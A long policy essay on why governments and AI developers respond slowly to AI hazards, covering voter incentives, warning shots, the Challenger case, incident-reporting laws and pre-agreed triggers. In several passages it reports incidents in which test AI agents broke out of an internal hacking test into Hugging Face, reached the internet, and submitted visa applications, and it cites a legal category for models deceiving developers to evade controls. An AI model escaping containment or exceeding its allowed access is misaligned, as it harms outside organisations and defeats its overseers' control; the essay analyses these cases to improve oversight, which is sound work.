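Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this by comparing US counties' votes for the president's party in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They allowed for each county's usual voting pattern and for national trends. Raising relief spending, which helps people after a disaster, from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party. The average cost was about $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending, for example on flood defences, had no detectable effect on the vote.

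Healy and Malhotra estimate, however, that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage in a single four-year election cycle. Over all later years the saving comes to about $15, assuming a 4% interest rate and defences that lose 6% of their value a year. A 95% range based on their standard error runs from about $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average, so the next dollar would save less if governments had already chosen the most urgent projects.

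From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Before the 1988 election it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent 5 cents, or 1 cent excluding a firefighting grant programme that was mostly a response to terrorism. This decline is what one would expect if politicians follow votes, although the study can't show that votes caused it.

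Voters seem to reward help that they personally receive, and they receive no payment when a flood is prevented. Only payments to individuals won votes. Voters ignored relief that went to communities, such as money for clearing debris. They also gave no more credit for preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term than for other projects, so the obvious explanation, that voters are shortsighted, doesn't fit very well.

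A rule that prevents an AI agent from breaking into a hospital's computer systems has the same political disadvantage as a flood defence, because the patients it protects will never know that they benefited. The comparison isn't exact, since floods are familiar and AI rules mostly cost companies rather than taxpayers. The study found only that voters failed to reward preparedness, but they might punish a politician who slows down a popular technology.

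### Blame, industry and China

An official may also think about blame. Suppose that missing a real hazard would bring nine times as much blame as raising a false alarm. To minimise expected blame, the official would act when the probability of danger was above 10%, so one failed safety test, which puts it at 15%, would be enough. But if there were a two-in-three chance that the disaster would happen after the official had left office and could no longer be blamed, the expected blame for missing the hazard would fall to three times that for a false alarm. The threshold would rise to 25%, and the official would wait despite the failed test.

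The numbers are invented, but a false alarm does usually become obvious quickly, while a neglected hazard may take years to do any harm. In 1976, for example, the swine flu warning soon proved to be a false alarm because no epidemic occurred.

Fear of blame can hold back new technology, as the slow approval of irradiated food suggests. When a product needs approval before sale, an official who waits keeps it off the market. In the United States, developers can usually release AI models unless someone intervenes, so an official who waits lets the release go ahead.

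Governments also depend on the industry for growth. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a politician who slowed the industry might reduce the value of voters' savings. The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by over 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House. The paper adds that France and Germany successfully pressed for weaker rules on the most general AI models because they were worried about competitiveness.

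Lobbying spending alone doesn't show how much influence a company has, or whether it is pushing for or against regulation. OpenAI, for example, says it welcomes federal rules. The gap in expertise between developers and regulators may matter more than lobbying. Wilkinson and colleagues note that regulators lack the computing power and technical staff to evaluate models independently, so they rely on what developers tell them. Officials who depend on a company for evidence will find it hard to act before the company wants them to.

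Competition between the United States and China resembles the game between the two companies, but the countries trust each other less and no government can enforce an agreement between them. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home. They also argue that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to its companies' model weights and training methods. Without such checks, neither side can be very confident that the other is holding back.

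The reactions to Amodei's essay fit this description. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

Competition with China is also a convenient argument for people who oppose regulation for other reasons. The argument is strongest against a long American pause in training, but has little force against requiring a company to secure its own test machines, because letting agents break into Hugging Face doesn't help a developer's country compete.

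### Warning shots and policy windows

These incentives may be strong enough that governments will act only after something goes wrong. Many people who work on AI governance expect the politics to change in response to a *warning shot*, an incident that does limited harm but reveals a larger hazard.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied *focusing events*, rare and highly visible shocks that concentrate harm and draw sustained attention to a problem. Such an event can bring in new supporters for a policy and make inaction look damaging. John Kingdon, also a political scientist, argued that major policy change needs a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics at the same time. When all three coincide, a *policy window* opens, usually briefly. A focusing event can get a problem recognised and may improve the politics, but it doesn't provide a workable solution.

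Wilkinson and colleagues apply this argument to AI. They expect rapid progress on international rules only after a crisis, and argue that a crisis helps most where institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. They therefore want governments to draft agreements before a crisis so that they can adopt them quickly when it occurs. Past crises give this view some support.

| Event | What was in place | International result |
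|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | An international nuclear agency, but almost no harm outside the plant | No treaty |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | A UN negotiating process, and industry interest in substitutes | Montreal Protocol in 28 months |
| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 1986 | The same nuclear agency, with the Soviet Union as a member | Two binding conventions in five months |
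| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | New bank capital rules and a stronger monitoring board |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | National cyber agencies, but no international body in charge | Very little |
| Covid-19, from 2020 | The World Health Organization, but rival governments | A pandemic treaty in 2025, without the United States |

After Chernobyl, radioactive fallout crossed Europe and left little doubt about its source. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had staff who could draft treaties and experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted. Governments used the agency to agree conventions on early notification and mutual assistance. Creating a new body first would probably have taken years.

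Scientists discovered the ozone hole long after work toward limiting CFCs had begun. The UN Environment Programme had built a framework for negotiations, and DuPont, a leading producer of CFCs, had dropped its opposition to limits because it expected to profit from substitutes. When the discovery changed public opinion, a treaty could therefore follow fairly quickly. Had scientists found the hole in 1975, governments would have had the same reason for alarm but much less groundwork for a treaty.

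WannaCry is the closest of these cases to an AI hacking incident. The malicious program infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day, and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain then reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but Wilkinson and colleagues say little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism.

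Preparation seems to make rapid agreement possible without making it likely. Covid-19 killed millions of people in almost every country, and the World Health Organization already had decades of experience. Governments still competed for vaccines and argued about where the virus came from, and the eventual treaty took more than three years to negotiate and has no direct means of enforcement. The 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA was still in place, but the accident led only to a non-binding action plan.

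These are also famous cases that researchers chose because they seemed instructive, so we can't use them to estimate how often a crisis leads to useful rules. A fair sample would include many accidents that changed nothing and that nobody writes about now.

The Hugging Face breach, four months after the Chatham House paper, was a fairly good test of the theory. The problem was visible and Congress had a bill ready, but the president opposed new rules, so Kingdon's third condition was missing. This limits how far the advice to draft agreements in advance helps, because a draft, unlike the powers the European Commission already had, still has to overcome the political opposition that blocked earlier drafts.

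### What people learn from an incident

Even a clear warning shot may fail to alarm people because it does limited harm. "It's easy to dismiss this incident because no one was hurt," Amodei wrote of the Hugging Face breach, as quoted in The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*. He thought a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have done catastrophic damage.

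People may also grow used to incidents. The breach at Hugging Face was worldwide news, but OpenAI's hundredth notice to an affected organisation probably wasn't. If each incident is only slightly worse than the last, none may stand out enough to open a policy window. OpenAI itself has not become slower to act so far, and it responded much faster in September than in May. Repeated incidents may teach the engineers who handle them to respond better, even as other people lose interest.

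Another danger is that people draw the wrong lesson. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, Americans saw it as a warning that they were falling behind. Within a year Congress had passed an education law to produce more scientists, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's annual budget had tripled. The response was fast and effective, but its purpose was to speed up a race. A demonstration of a powerful Chinese model could likewise push American AI policy toward racing, even if the most important fact about the model was that nobody could control it.

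The Hugging Face breach gives some support to both stricter controls on developers' tests and looser safeguards on their models, since safeguards on American models hindered the investigators. Which of these becomes law will depend partly on who has a proposal ready and can explain the incident first, so preparation helps advocates of a bad policy just as much as advocates of a good one.

Waiting for a warning shot also assumes that a small incident will come before a large one, which nothing guarantees. In terms of the earlier rule, someone who waits is betting that r, the share of the loss that action can still prevent, will stay high until the warning arrives and governments respond to it.

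### The 2026 election as evidence

The November election gave some reason to think that American politicians' incentives had changed. In an exit poll, most voters said that AI and data centres mattered to their choice, a result that would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier. Some winners also campaigned on the subject. Crowell & Moring mention William Lawrence, elected to the House from Michigan, who built his campaign around opposition to local data centres and called for a pause in AI development.

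The clearest votes were on data centres. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them, according to Crowell & Moring. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from costs linked to data centres. No bill on frontier model safety had advanced as far.

Healy and Malhotra's findings suggest why. A higher electricity bill affects a voter directly every month, much as a relief payment does, while the benefit of a safer model is shared by everyone and mostly invisible. Exit polls also record what people say mattered to them, which may differ from what changed their vote. Better evidence would be a member of Congress from a district with no data centre nearby losing votes for blocking a safety bill.

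## Channels that carry warnings

Even a politician who wants to act on an AI hazard has to hear about it first. The first person to notice is usually an engineer reading a log. The warning then has to pass through a manager, the company's executives and a government agency before it reaches an official with the power to act. Anyone along the way can misread it, soften it or set it aside. In the Hugging Face case, the warning of late May stalled somewhere inside OpenAI for nearly eight weeks.

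### How anomalies become normal

The best-studied example of a warning lost inside an organisation is the Challenger disaster. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold had stiffened the two rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint.

NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had known about trouble with the joints for more than four years. By design, hot gas was never supposed to reach the rings, but engineers found an eroded ring after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. They studied the damage, calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal, and classed the erosion as an acceptable risk. Similar damage on later flights fell within the range they had already accepted. In January 1985, after the coldest launch yet, they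 found that gas had blown past the first ring. Shuttle flights continued because they reasoned that the second ring would hold.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People find something the design did not predict, investigate it and judge the risk acceptable. That decision becomes the standard for judging the next anomaly, which may be slightly worse. In Vaughan's account, managers followed NASA's procedures for assessing risk and recorded their reasons at every step, so the gradual change in standards looked to them like ordinary engineering. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

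A run of safe flights is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger broke up on the 25th shuttle flight. If a defect destroys one flight in 25, the chance of getting through the first 24 safely is (24/25)²⁴, or about 38%.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature they had experience with. The forecast was far colder. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers conferred in private and overruled their engineers. The Marshall managers considered the matter settled at their level, and the officials who made the final launch decision never learned that anyone had objected.

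The engineers could have made a stronger case. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. It counted damage on all four launches at 63°F or below and on only 3 of 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold launches would be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. (This slightly overstates the case, because the commission could choose its dividing line after seeing the data.)

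Deviance may also have become normal in OpenAI's hacking test, where the stray file, the note and the message board all appeared without visible disaster. OpenAI has not said why it let the test continue in June, so this is a guess. One safeguard is to compare each anomaly with what the test was originally meant to allow, instead of with the previous anomaly.

### Escalation rules and whistleblowers

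An escalation rule specifies what staff must report, to whom and how soon. With one, an engineer doesn't have to decide at the weekend whether something is worth a director's time. The rule works best if people have to pass on a concern even when they disagree with it. Before the Challenger launch, managers would have had to tell the launch officials about the engineers' objection and explain why they had rejected it. The officials might still have launched, but they would have decided for themselves whether the objection justified a delay.

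Such a rule does little for an employee whose superiors don't want to hear the warning. Whistleblower protection is meant for that situation. It forbids employers to punish someone for reporting a danger or a breach of the law. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the nonprofit news outlet CalMatters (2025). They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. The law exempts these employees' reports from public-records requests, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53*.

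SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. An engineer on another team who happens to notice a problem may not count as a covered employee, and would then have to rely on more general employment law. A covered employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. In May 2026, someone who had only seen test agents reach the internet would have struggled to show reasonable cause on either ground.

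It is also unclear which companies the law covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found that in late January, xAI and OpenAI were the only companies publicly known to meet the law's definition of a frontier developer. That definition depends on how much computing power a company used to train a model, which companies often keep secret. Employees at other companies might not have known whether they were protected.

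Even broad protection only helps with warnings that people are afraid to give. Thiokol's engineers did speak up, and nothing published so far suggests that OpenAI's staff kept quiet out of fear. A complaint to an attorney general is also slow, so it could expose a company that has hidden test results for months but would rarely stop an AI agent that can take over a network in an afternoon.

### What developers must report

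Once a company's leaders know about a hazard, they may have to tell someone outside the company. The main disclosure rules differ in almost every respect.

| Rule | What to report | To whom | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation |
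| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Safety incidents | An office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days from learning that the model was involved | None under the voluntary code; under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
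| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule | Cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors | The public | Four business days from deciding that the incident is material | No fixed sum; the SEC can take enforcement action |

The California deadlines come from the statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. The New York entry is based on Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement when she signed the act. The EU code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. An explainer by the Singapore broadcaster CNA notes that the SEC rule applies only to public companies, so it does not cover privately owned developers.

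The definitions leave out a lot. Most critical safety incidents under SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and may not have met that description, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it to California. The breach fits the EU code's cybersecurity category better, at least for a model on sale in Europe. CNA's explainer concludes that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly.

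California also accepts reports from the public, according to a legislative analysis by the California Legislature, so warnings don't have to go through the company. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports, if any, the office has received.

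Deadlines like these cover only the first report to a government office. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill from June 2026, would also set a deadline for passing reports on. Developers would have seven days from discovery to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have 48 hours to pass the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and committee chairs, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

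### When the clock starts

A deadline's starting point often matters more than its length. Suppose a model misbehaves on day 0, an employee notices on day 40, and the company confirms what happened on day 60. The table shows the last day a report would be on time.

| Deadline | Counted from the event | Counted from discovery | Counted from confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Day 1 | Day 41 | Day 61 |
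| 72 hours | Day 3 | Day 43 | Day 63 |
| 7 days | Day 7 | Day 47 | Day 67 |
| 15 days | Day 15 | Day 55 | Day 75 |

In this example, a report due 15 days after discovery arrives on day 55, six days earlier than one due 24 hours after confirmation, even though the 24-hour deadline sounds stricter. Counting from the event would be stricter still, but every such deadline here would pass weeks before anyone knew there was something to report. That might push a company to read its logs sooner, but it would also make honest companies break the law through no fault of their own and give them a reason to stay silent once they were late.

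A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53's deadline as 15 days "of the incident", but the statute counts from the incident's discovery. In the example, the deadline would fall on day 15 under the committee's wording and on day 55 under the statute. The statute is also ambiguous, because a company could argue that it has not discovered a *critical safety incident* until it has confirmed that the event was critical. The deadline would then fall on day 75.

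If a reporting deadline runs from when a company confirms an incident, the company can gain time by investigating slowly. The SEC partly guards against this by requiring companies to decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay after discovering it. A rule could also start the deadline when the company knew or should have known about the incident. If a competent company would have read the log on day 7, a 72-hour deadline would then expire on day 10. Regulators and lawyers would still have plenty of room to dispute when the company should have known.

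In October 2026, OpenAI and Singapore disagreed about how soon companies should report incidents. K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said on 13 October that his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. He was responding to OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare intrusion. Two days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, promised immediate notice once the company was "confident" it had identified an incident, but gave no timeline, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. In the example, Singapore would hear on day 40 under its request and on about day 60 under OpenAI's promise.

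Lehane's defence was that some governments prefer a deep analysis, while others "just want to know as soon as we know". He added that governments should set their own deadlines but would benefit from common standards. A company can satisfy both groups by sending a short notice first and the analysis later. Airlines already do this in the United States, where the first notice of an accident describes the damage only "so far as is known". Nuclear plants have to keep updating the regulator after their first call.

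Where a warning is sent also affects how quickly someone reads it. OpenAI's message to Australia went to a public mailbox, where even an urgent warning can sit among routine questions. A named contact and a phone line staffed at night would cost very little.

### The White House changes its approach

On 9 October the leaders of President Trump's Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They were reacting to Anthropic's disclosure that one of its test models had submitted visa applications to the State Department months earlier. The leaders called the process "not optional" but did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

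The statement also didn't define an incident or specify when "immediately" begins. Its legal basis was weak, because no federal law required such reports and the White House Accord was voluntary. On 17 October Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, cited the Anthropic case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). If officials were still considering it, the instruction of 9 October was closer to a public threat than to a rule. A threat may still persuade companies that want government contracts and goodwill to report. Meanwhile, Stan reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, took charge of building a reporting system for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

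On 12 November, 34 days after the instruction, the task force turned to encouragement. Published accounts disagree about whom it wanted to encourage:

- Shorouk News, an Egyptian outlet relaying Bloomberg's interview with an unnamed official, says the task force asked agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, so that AI companies would report serious ones.
- CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes options to let providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, report attacks without fear of legal consequences.
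- Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief from enforcement for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed.

Under the last two accounts, the recommendation would protect victims. A hospital that expects a fine for weak security has a reason to hide an attack, and its report might be the first warning of a runaway agent. Relief for the developer that released the agent is harder to justify, because it would weaken that developer's incentive to act early. The published accounts don't make clear whether the recommendation covers both groups.

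### Penalties and protection

A simple model shows why a government might use both threats and relief. Let R be what a company loses by disclosing an incident, q the chance that the incident will come out anyway, and F the extra cost if people learn that the company hid it, including fines and lost trust. Reporting costs R. Hiding costs q × (R + F) on average. A company acting purely in its own interest reports when

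F > R × (1 − q) / q.

| Chance that the incident comes out anyway | Extra cost needed if disclosure costs $20 million | Extra cost needed if disclosure costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $180 million | $45 million |
| 50% | $20 million | $5 million |
| 90% | $2.2 million | $0.6 million |

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be enough by itself in only one of the six cases, though lost trust would add to the penalty, perhaps by a lot. Legal protection for reporters moves a company from the middle column to the right-hand one, which cuts the necessary penalty by three-quarters. Raising the chance of exposure from 10% to 50% cuts it even more, by almost 90%, so a government that can discover incidents for itself needs much smaller fines.

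The model assumes the incident has already happened. If protecting a company's report also excuses the company from paying its victims, the company has less reason to prevent the next incident. Aviation has half a century of experience protecting reports without excusing the harm they describe.

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no channel carried the warning to TWA.

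The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports and created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes identifying details before sharing what it learns.

A pilot who files a report can still be found to have broken a rule, but the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

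- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot became aware of it or should have.

The terms exclude accidents, so pilots can't use a report to escape responsibility for a crash. The system has received about two million reports since 1976, including roughly 100,000 a year in recent years.

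That is good evidence that people will report their mistakes to a body that can't punish them, but much weaker evidence that the reports prevent accidents. Flying became far safer over the same period, but aircraft, air traffic control and training also improved, and nobody ran a trial that withheld the reporting system from some airlines. The reports also can't be used to measure how common a danger is, because pilots choose whether to file, and those who think the FAA may have noticed their mistake have the strongest reason to do so.

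An FAA-style waiver can protect a pilot's licence, but it would not shield an AI company from lawsuits or bad publicity, and the company also has shareholders and a share price to consider. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft and make similar mistakes, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. Immunity might therefore work better for individual engineers than for their employers.

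NASA's independence may be the easiest part of its model to copy, but the US government has so far done the opposite. The Super Intelligence Force's leaders include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A developer that admits wrongdoing to the task force is therefore also admitting it to the head of an agency that could sue.

Aviation also has a compulsory channel. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately, while the protected reports mostly concern smaller errors and near misses. AI incident reporting could follow the same division, with penalties for hiding serious incidents and protection for reporting harmless ones. The British government said on 12 October that it would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's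 *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

Other companies also need the warnings, as TWA did in 1974. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share information about risks, near misses and safeguards with one another as well as with governments. Only developers that contribute would receive the others' reports, which would give them a reason to take part even without fines. Commercially sensitive details, such as plans for training runs, would go only to governments.

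### Too many reports

A channel can also fail because it carries too many reports. Suppose an agency receives 2,000 reports a month, of which ten are serious, and has enough experts to examine 120. If the experts pick reports at random, they will find fewer than one serious case a month on average. If a narrower reporting rule produced only 100 reports, including six of the serious ones, the experts could examine every report and find all six.

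Quick screening can make the broad rule work better than the narrow one. If a first reader correctly flags 80% of the serious reports and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the experts receive about 108 reports, including eight serious ones. NASA works roughly like this, with at least two analysts reading each report and passing urgent hazards to the FAA. An agency that broadens its reporting rule without hiring first readers could know less than before.

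The people who receive reports also have to understand them. Kolt and colleagues say that a receiving agency needs technical expertise, legal authority, independence and the ability to protect secrets. They suggest that specialist agencies might receive the reports in their own fields, so a report of a biological hazard would go straight to biosecurity experts. This would avoid a handover, though there could be incidents across two fields that no agency takes responsibility for.

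A clearer definition of an incident can reduce the number of useless reports. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, with claims about what the model can't do and evidence for each. A developer might claim, for example, that its model can't help someone without cyber expertise attack the electricity grid. Any later event that weakened one of the claims would count as an incident, and the company would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it.

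Ortega contrasts this with the OECD's broader wording, which covers events that "could plausibly lead" to serious harm. An engineer on night duty may not know whether a strange request about a water plant meets that standard. Checking the request against a written list of claims should be easier, because specialists have done much of the thinking in advance. The first report would be a short form or a call to a 24-hour line, and the agency would help contain the incident if necessary.

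The deadline is similar to those in other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity, and laboratories have 24 hours after a genetically engineered organism escapes containment. These rules also cover near misses. In 2024 a nuclear operator had to report that a backup containment structure had been out of service for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

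The proposal gives developers an incentive to claim as little as possible, since a company that has claimed nothing has nothing to report. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as a claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But broad claims bring back the vagueness that the list was meant to remove. The proposal also leaves open how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim.

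It also covers only publicly released models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so the 24-hour deadline would not have applied. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use as well. A case for a hacking test would presumably include the claim that the agents can't reach the internet, and OpenAI would then have had to report the first sighting in May.

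## Triggers agreed in advance

When a warning reaches the right person, that person still has to decide what to do. OpenAI's on-call staff had a fairly accurate warning on 27 June 2026, and they let the test continue. A *trigger* is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a specified action, so the decision is made before the warning arrives.

In the example of the developer whose model opened a server outside its test, security staff understood the problem on day 26, but engineers did not finish disconnecting the test machines until day 54. If the company had already agreed to disconnect the machines after any connection outside a test, and had let the security team order it, the engineers would have finished on day 30. The safety committee would still have argued about whether a disconnection was worth the lost work, but it would have done so months earlier, without delaying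 the response. The trigger would not have shortened the 20 days before anyone read the log.

A trigger can also reduce the blame an official faces for a false alarm, because the official can point to the agreed rule. Without one, they may have to defend their personal judgement for years. But the organisation gives up some flexibility, because the people who write a trigger know less about the eventual hazard than the people who will have to apply it.

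### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has six parts. *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action Pilot* (2020), the plan that UN agencies and the Red Cross drew up for that year's monsoon in Bangladesh, gives an example of each.

| Part | What it settles | In the Bangladesh plan |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What to measure | Forecast water level at one gauging station on the Jamuna River |
| Threshold | How high is too high | 0.85 metres above the government's danger level, forecast five days ahead |
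| Action | What to do | Send about $53 to each selected household, protect livestock and tools, hand out health kits |
| Declarer | Who says that the threshold has been crossed | A team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent, which checks the forecasts twice a day |
| Resources | What pays for the action | $5.34 million set aside in a UN emergency fund, with approval letters already written |
| Override rule | Who can stop or change the action | The UN's senior official in the country may call a meeting to coordinate, but agencies can start without one |

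A trigger needs someone assigned to declare that it has been met, because otherwise everyone can see the number and wait for someone else to mention it. It also needs resources committed in advance, or the declaration will only start a search for funding. The override rule is the hardest part to write. If overriding is easy, people can ignore the trigger, but if it is impossible, they will abandon the whole rule the first time it produces an absurd result. One compromise is to let the action go ahead unless a named person stops it in writing by a deadline. OpenAI's newer rule for severe alerts works roughly like this, giving responders 30 minutes to establish that an alarm is false.

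### Where to put the threshold

A trigger has to fire early enough for the response to be ready when the hazard begins. Suppose the hazard begins when the indicator reaches level K, the response takes R months, and the indicator doubles every T months. The trigger then belongs at

K × 2^(−R/T).

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can do tasks that take skilled people 16 hours. If this time horizon doubles every four months and the developer needs eight months to build safeguards, the horizon will double twice in that time. The trigger for starting work should therefore be 16 × 2^(−8/4), or 4 hours. If the developer waited until its models reached 16 hours, they would reach 64 hours by the time the safeguards were ready.

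| Doubling time | Response takes 2 months | Response takes 8 months | Response takes 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 13 hours | 7.2 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 4 months | 11 hours | 4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 89 days | 10 hours | 2.4 hours | 13 minutes |

The right-hand column shows why using a trigger to start drafting a law is so unattractive. The trigger would have to fire while models still looked harmless, and few legislators would vote for a burden based on that evidence. Preparation helps by shortening R. If the developer designs its safeguards beforehand and needs only two months to install them, the trigger can rise from 4 hours to 11, which lets the developer wait for much better evidence before committing.

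A developer that tests infrequently needs a lower trigger. If it tests its models every three months, the horizon may pass the trigger just after a test and go unnoticed for three months. The developer should therefore plan for 11 months instead of eight, which puts the trigger at 2.4 hours.

The formula also assumes that someone can measure the indicator. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is about 6.5 times the bottom. With a four-month doubling time, the time horizon would take nearly 11 months to grow that much, which is longer than the whole eight-month response.

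If an estimate of 4 hours were uncertain in the same proportion, the true horizon could be anywhere from 2.1 to about 14 hours. The developer would be acting almost four months too early if the true horizon were 2.1 hours, and would have less than a month to do eight months' work if it were 14. To be reasonably sure of having the full eight months, the developer would have to act when the top of the interval reached 4 hours, at which point the central estimate would be only about 70 minutes.

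The Mythos interval is close to a worst case. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it can measure shorter horizons more precisely. A low trigger therefore has the advantage of falling within the range that the tests can measure reliably. K is probably the least certain number in the formula, because nobody has established what length of task a model must be able to complete before it becomes dangerous. If the true K is 8 hours instead of 16, the developer will be four months late however accurately it measures.

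All these uncertainties are reasons to set the trigger lower, which leads to more false alarms. A developer can limit the cost of false alarms by using two triggers, a low one for cheap preparation and a higher one for the expensive measure.

### Cash before a flood

The Bangladesh plan's readiness trigger fired if forecasters saw a more than 50% chance that the river would exceed, ten days later, a flow it reaches about once in five years. This released money for preparation, such as phoning households to check their details. The five-day trigger released the rest of the money.

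In the planners' analysis of past data, both triggers fired in 40% of cases, only the readiness trigger in 30%, and only the five-day trigger in the other 30%. About three in seven readiness alarms would therefore have been false, which is tolerable when a false alarm leads to little more than some phone calls. The UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data had tested the thresholds on historical floods, and the agencies revised them so that the two triggers would fire for the same floods more often.

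The UN approved the plan on 26 June 2020. The readiness trigger fired on 4 July and the five-day trigger on 11 July, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*. South Asia Monitor's *UN releases Bangladesh flood aid in record time* (2020) reported a UN spokesman's statement that $5.2 million became available within four hours of the warning, the fastest release in the organisation's history. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipating the Bangladesh floods in 2020* (2021) also says four hours but puts the sum at $2.8 million.

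The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, sent cash to 23,434 households, more than half of them on 14 July. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) calculates from satellite images that the money arrived, on average, seven days before the water peaked in the recipients' area. In the severe flood of 2019, cash from the same fund reached people 100 days after the peak.

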